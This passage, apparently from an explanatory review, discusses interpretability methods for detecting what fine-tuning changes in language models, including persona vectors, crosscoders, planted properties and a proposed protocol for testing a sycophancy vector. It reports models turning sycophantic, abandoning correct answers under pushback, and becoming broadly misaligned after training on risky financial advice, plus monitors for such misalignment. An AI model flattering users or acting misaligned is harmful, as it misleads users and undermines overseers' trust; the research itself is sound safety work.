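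The dictionary also depends on chance. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the directions in a dictionary of 512 directions reappeared when training started from different random numbers, compared with 54.5% in a dictionary of 32,768. Barez and colleagues report that frequent, clear features tend to be stable while rare ones vary. A trait such as malice may be rare in ordinary text, so the features that matter to a study of fine-tuning may be among the less stable ones.

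### Models with a known property

Researchers can evaluate all these methods better when they know the right answer. The strictest test is to build a small network by hand and check whether a method recovers how it works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a test for crosscoders. In real models, latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. A toy model with known factors showed the same gap when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 factors, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 factors, so the gap can come from the dictionary rather than from training.

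To test a method on full-sized language models, researchers plant a property by fine-tuning, for example by teaching a model a false fact, and check whether the method finds it. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues warned in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025) that planted properties can be far too easy to find. They studied 33 such models and averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. The average alone often revealed the training data. For a model trained to love cats through sequences of numbers, translating the average into tokens gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

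An AI agent used this information to try to work out what each model had been trained for. It identified the general purpose in 91% of cases, after at most five exchanges with the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, with up to 50 exchanges. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

The traces probably appear because every training example shares a subject, so the model lowers its loss by representing that subject all the time. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text mostly hid the traces from the agent, but it could also weaken the planted belief. Models fine-tuned on thousands of evil responses and little else have similarly narrow training data, so a persona vector that detects the change in them may miss a similar trait that emerges from varied data.

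Researchers who plant a property in a model still have to stipulate what that property is, because they know what they trained on but have to infer what the model learned. Some of the 33 models were trained only on risky financial advice and became more broadly misaligned. "Risky advice" and "misalignment" would both reasonably describe the planted property.

### Predictions made before training

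A prediction about independently scored behaviour can turn out to be wrong, unlike a definition. For instance, researchers could write down before training that the models with the lowest projections will give the fewest harmful answers, then find that they don't.

Aamir and Bin Adil's plan shows that such failures happen. They predicted that pushback would make models of every size abandon correct answers more often than fix wrong ones. In the smallest Qwen model, the rate of these flips was five times the rate of corrections, but in the largest it was only 0.7 times as high. The prediction concerned behaviour and did not depend on their direction, yet it was specific enough to be wrong. Grant and colleagues' correct forecasts about which persona vectors protect against which traits are impressive because they were also specific enough to be wrong.

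A correct prediction favours one name for a vector over another only if the predicted result is more likely under the first name. A theatrical villain should score highly whether the vector represents evil or dread, so a high score leaves the odds between them unchanged. But suppose plainly worded malicious advice has a 0.8 probability of scoring highly if the vector represents evil and 0.2 if it represents dread. A high score would then multiply the odds in favour of "evil" by four.

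Researchers can also predict misaligned behaviour without labelling the latents they use. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* includes a baseline that uses an autoencoder trained only on the original model's activations. The baseline measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model along each of the 256 latents and fits a formula that predicts misaligned behaviour from those shifts. Observed behaviour determines how much weight each latent gets, so nobody has to decide which one is "evil". Researchers still have to choose the behavioural test that defines misalignment.

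### Is a useful direction enough?

Some researchers would say that a direction needs no further justification once it predicts and controls behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By that standard, there is a good case for Anthropic's persona vectors, because they flagged harmful training data that a language model had missed. Their usefulness for this doesn't depend on what they are called.

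This defence justifies using the vector, but it would work equally well if the vector were called "direction 87". Xu and Sun use Cronbach and Meehl's terms to explain what a name requires. Naming a vector after the way researchers built it gives an operational definition, but construct validity also requires evidence that the vector affects the named concept more than neighbouring concepts.

This matters because people use a direction's name to predict what will happen in untested cases. Someone who installs an "evil" monitor will expect it to catch a calm poisoner and ignore a gloomy poem. Someone who adds a "hallucination" vector during fine-tuning probably won't check whether refusals have changed, although Tang and colleagues found that refusals changed much more than hallucination did.

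A pragmatist can answer that a name is only shorthand for a set of predictions, and that the poisoner and the poem are two more predictions to test. This view is reasonable, but it means that success on a few tasks supports the name only for those tasks, so the name still needs further justification. Usefulness also depends on the alternatives. For example, asking the models that Xu and Sun studied for Kantian advice would have been a better way to get it.

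### A protocol for one training study

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on 5,000 conversations in which the assistant politely stands by correct answers. Its researchers want to know whether this makes the model less sycophantic, and whether a change along a sycophancy vector is the reason. They could proceed as follows:

1. Define the behaviour as switching from a correct answer to a wrong one after an objection. List attributes that could be mistaken for it, such as warmth, hedging and response length. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a guide to measuring social concepts in text, recommends making such a list before any modelling.
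2. Build sycophancy vectors from several independently written descriptions, a warmth vector by the same recipe, and some random vectors. Keep the final test questions and their judge out of this step.
3. Test the vectors on the original model. Keep a sycophancy vector only if it ranks new examples well and removing it reduces flips more than removing the warmth or random vectors. When steering with the vectors, compare them at strengths that have equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker do.
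4. Write down the predictions, the smallest change that would matter and the result that would count as failure.
5. Train three copies of the model on the 5,000 conversations mixed with ordinary ones, and three more for the same number of steps on ordinary conversations alone.
6. Count flips on 400 new questions. Measure projections on the fixed and re-estimated vectors, using the same texts for every model.
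7. Undo the change along each vector and count flips again.
8. Train a crosscoder to look for other changes, and have someone who doesn't know the predictions label what it finds.

The seventh step tests the explanation itself. The researchers run the original and trained models on the same text and replace the trained model's activation with

h′ = h_after + [(h_before − h_after) · v̂] v̂

This restores the original projection on v̂ and leaves everything perpendicular to it as training made it. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues used the same operation to test their activation differences. If the change along v̂ caused the improvement, flips should return. The share that returns is

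(flips after restoring − flips after training) / (flips before training − flips after training)

If the flip rate was 30% before training, 12% after it and 21% after restoring the projection, restoring it reversed 9 of the 18 points of the drop, a share of half. If the flip rate is 13% after restoring a random vector's projection, that share is about 6%. With 400 questions, the difference between 21% and 13% is about three standard errors, which is enough to distinguish the two results.

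The researchers should decide in advance how they will read each outcome:

| Flips after training | Restoring the sycophancy projection | Restoring the warmth projection | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Half return | Almost none return | The change along the sycophancy vector accounts for about half of the improvement |
| Fewer | Half return | Half return | Something common to both vectors may be responsible, and the name "sycophancy" lacks support |
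| Fewer | Almost none return | Almost none return | Training worked in another way, or the model no longer uses the old vectors |
| Unchanged | Not applicable | Not applicable | Training did not reduce this form of sycophancy, even if the projection fell |

If the third outcome occurs, the researchers can repeat the restoration with re-estimated vectors to test whether rotation is the reason. Flips should stay about the same in the control models. If they fall there too, the conversations about standing by correct answers may not have caused the improvement.
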